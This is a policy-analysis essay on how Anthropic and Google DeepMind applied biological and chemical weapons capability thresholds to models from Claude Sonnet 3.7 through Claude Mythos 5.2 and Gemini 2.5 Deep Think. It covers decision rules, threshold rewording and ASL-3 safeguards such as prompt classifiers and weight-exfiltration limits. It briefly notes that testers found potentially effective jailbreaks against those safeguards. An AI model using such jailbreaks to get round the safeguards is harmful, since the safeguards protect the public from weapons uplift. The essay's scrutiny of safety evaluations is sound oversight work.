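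Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 3.7 raises some doubt about how evenly the company applied the rule. Anthropic conceded that the model's score on a long virology task could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In the planning trial, one Anthropic employee who used the model scored 91 percent. The company had registered 80 percent as a sign of danger, though that mark applied to the group's average.

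Anthropic cleared Sonnet 3.7 partly because every plan still contained a critical failure. Every participant who used Opus 4 also made critical failures, but the company did not consider that reassuring enough. Anthropic may have become stricter by May, but any change was small, because it cleared Sonnet 4 at the same time on similarly mixed results.

### Safeguards chosen before the verdict

When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after that launch it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model whatever the tests showed. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became compulsory, and it expected to need practice in running them.

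The ASL-3 label on Opus 4 is weak evidence about the model's capabilities, since the model would have received it anyway. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's separate statement that its evaluations could rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, does not make clear whether the company's policy required the safeguards or merely allowed them. It says that the policy requires stronger safeguards for a model the company has not found to be sufficiently far below a threshold, but then describes the decision as consistent with a policy that "allows us to err on the side of caution". Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without the safeguards only if they were optional. The policy's text supports reading them as required once the company had failed to rule the threshold out, but the company had voluntarily decided to add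 them before then.

Having safeguards ready also made it easier to admit doubt. A prepared company can concede that its tests are inconclusive and still release the model on schedule, whereas an unprepared one would have to delay. The same incentive may have affected OpenAI's verdicts on o3 and ChatGPT agent. Sonnet 4 is only partial evidence that it did not influence Anthropic, because the company's advance decision applied to its most advanced model, which was not Sonnet 4.

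The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan prompts and answers during a conversation and block dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice.

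In a test of single harmful requests, Opus 4 gave slightly more harmful answers than Sonnet 3.7, partly because it was better at biology. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology requests. But Anthropic worries most about attacks that involve long conversations and jailbreaks. Its testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic then worked to fix.

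Anthropic called the verdict provisional and left open the option of removing the protections if further testing cleared Opus 4. But in September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. Anthropic also reports on its website that it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is the current label for the lower threshold, so a Sonnet model now gets protections that Sonnet 4 did not need.

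The 2026 wording cannot have caused that. If anything, shortening the list of weapons and dropping the 2023 baseline made the lower threshold harder to reach, so a model that reaches it now would almost certainly have reached the 2025 version too.

### What version 1.0 would have said

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy does not include the biology tests or cut-offs needed to work out how Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 would have done under its preset tests. It gives both for a different danger, a model that copies itself and survives without human help. For that danger, Anthropic published five sample tasks and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. The cut-off was passing half the tasks.

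Anthropic ran catastrophic-risk assessments while version 1.0 was in force, and its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) covers them. But Anthropic changed its tests as models improved, so the 2024 assessments do not show what a version 1.0 test would have looked like in 2025.

The best available substitute is to take the tests Anthropic used in 2025 and imagine each one as the preset alarm.

| If this had been the preset alarm | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
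|---|---|---|
| Average of 80% in the planning trial | No alarm | No alarm |
| Expert level on 27 of 33 weapons questions | No alarm | No alarm |
| More than 80% on a long virology task | No alarm | Alarm |
| At least 50% on a long virology task | Alarm | Alarm |
| Average expert score on virology questions with images | Alarm | Alarm |

Only the third row reproduces Anthropic's 2025 verdicts. Version 1.0 could therefore have produced the same change, an earlier one or none, depending on a choice that Anthropic never made public.

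The sixfold buffer makes an earlier alarm more likely. If Opus 4 was exactly at the danger point, Sonnet 3.7 would have set off the alarm if it had at least a sixth of Opus 4's effective compute. Anthropic has not published either model's effective compute. It also could not say where the danger point was, which is why its verdict was precautionary.

The buffer may not have worked as planned, either. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one domain, which it did not name, "were not explicitly designed" to establish the buffer's sixfold margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Even someone with the company's private test results might be unable to tell whether an alarm built as version 1.0 specified would have gone off.

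An alarm would also have had different consequences from the precautionary verdict of 2025. If the ASL-3 security measures had been ready, Anthropic would have activated them and continued training. If not, it would have paused training and investigated whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had been, Anthropic would have written new tests and updated the policy before resuming training. Anthropic was preparing its safeguards in early 2025, so an alarm from Sonnet 3.7 could have caused a pause, while one from Opus 4 might have changed little.

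### Google DeepMind's early warning

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that a model had reached an alert threshold, but did not report that any model had reached the critical level. Its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that year placed the model below the CBRN critical level because no Gemini model consistently or completely got users past the main bottlenecks. In August, the company released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning at once before answering. According to the model card, Deep Think reached the early-warning alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1.

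Both assessments used version 2.0 of the framework, so new wording cannot have caused the alert. The most likely cause is that Deep Think's extra reasoning made it more capable. But outsiders cannot confirm that Google DeepMind applied the same alert threshold to both models, because it does not publish the threshold.

The amateur level of May 2024 would probably have led to the same result if the alert came from biological tests, the only kind relevant to that level. A model that gives detailed technical help to someone with few resources would usually help a non-expert too. But if Deep Think mainly helped trained scientists who lacked money, it might have come close to only the later level.

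The older wording of the critical level makes little difference to the verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that cannot reliably get people past the bottlenecks does not significantly enable an amateur to develop a threat or greatly increase a poorly resourced group's ability to cause mass casualties. For Deep Think, an alert does not establish whether the model has reached the critical level, under any wording.

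The decision rule matters more in this case. A model that has set off Google DeepMind's alert may soon reach the critical level, so it would have had great difficulty meeting Anthropic's requirement to be far enough below that level. Under Anthropic's rule, Deep Think would probably have counted as having reached it, even with the same scores and threshold wording.

Google DeepMind reworded the critical level in September 2025, and two months later, in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it again placed a model below that level. It judged that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and sometimes usable information, but generally not enough to significantly enhance what attackers with low to medium resources could do. Version 3.0 had added the attackers with medium resources and dropped the word "significantly", and both edits should have made the level easier to reach. But the company seems to have kept requiring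 significant help, so the new wording apparently had little effect on the verdict.

Google DeepMind introduced the tracked level only in April 2026, so readers comparing Deep Think with a 2026 model such as Gemini 4 Argon should use the part of the newer report about the critical level.

### Anthropic's higher threshold, before and after May 2026

Anthropic has reached the same verdict on its higher threshold under three different wordings. In May 2025 it found Opus 4 "substantially below" the level at which a model would give major help to expert teams. The evidence for this was thinner than the evidence on the lower threshold. One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model for two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. On four of six computing tasks related to pathogens, every model Anthropic tested scored clearly below the level of concern. Models could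 find leaked answers to some of the other tasks in published papers.

Anthropic later collected stronger evidence. A subsequent system card lists a virology uplift trial for the higher threshold and expert testing with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic reworded the threshold in February 2026 and again in May. The next table covers the models it judged under those two wordings, and the last column gives each model's probable result under the other wording.

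| Model | Wording applied | Anthropic's verdict | Under the other 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February | Below | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Below | Probably below |
| Claude Mythos 5 | May | Below, but "a much less clear judgment" | Uncertain |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | May | Below, "with some uncertainty" | Uncertain |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | May | Below | Uncertain |

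The May rewrite did not visibly change any verdict, since every model was below the threshold before and after it. But it may have prevented a change for Mythos 5. Anthropic conceded that the model could give significant uplift, but has not published a judgment on whether that uplift extended to the far more destructive weapons that the February wording required. The last two rows are uncertain for the same reason, assuming the later Mythos models are at least as capable as Mythos 5.

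The case that Anthropic changed the wording to keep a favorable verdict is weakest for Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 weaker than Mythos Preview, which it had already cleared, and even Mowshowitz did not believe Opus 4.8 had crossed the old threshold. The new wording became more useful to the company with Mythos 5.

The standard of proof could matter as much as the wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic was 95 percent sure Mythos Preview was below the threshold and 70 percent sure about Mythos 5. If Anthropic reports its best judgment, both models are below the threshold. If it requires 90 percent confidence to clear a model, it must treat Mythos 5 as having reached the threshold, even though the wording is the same. "A much less clear judgment" sounds more like a best judgment than like the demonstration Anthropic required of itself for CBRN-3 in 2025.

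Although Anthropic kept Mythos 5 officially below the threshold, it responded to the doubt by introducing protections against novel weapons. It had also strengthened safeguards for Opus 4 in May 2025 while that model's status was uncertain, but it treated Opus 4 as having reached the threshold. Anyone who counts only the verdicts would see Opus 4 as more dangerous and Mythos 5 as safe, although the company was unsure about both.

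### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A threshold concerns what the underlying model can do, so the two names do not represent two levels of biological capability.

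Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold. His agreement is useful evidence because he had opposed the May rewrite and had little reason to defend its results. It supports the verdict under the current wording but doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 would also have been below the February threshold.

He doubted, however, that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's recent approach gives some support to that doubt. It skipped new trials with human participants for Opus 4.8 because the model did not seem to go beyond Mythos Preview. This saves months of work and is reasonable when each model is only a little better than the last, in much the same ways. It is riskier if a model suddenly gains one particular skill, such as telling a promising hypothesis from a bad one. Anthropic had cited weakness at that skill as a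 reason for clearing Mythos Preview. If a later model gained it, general scores might barely move, and the company could carry over a verdict whose main reason no longer held.
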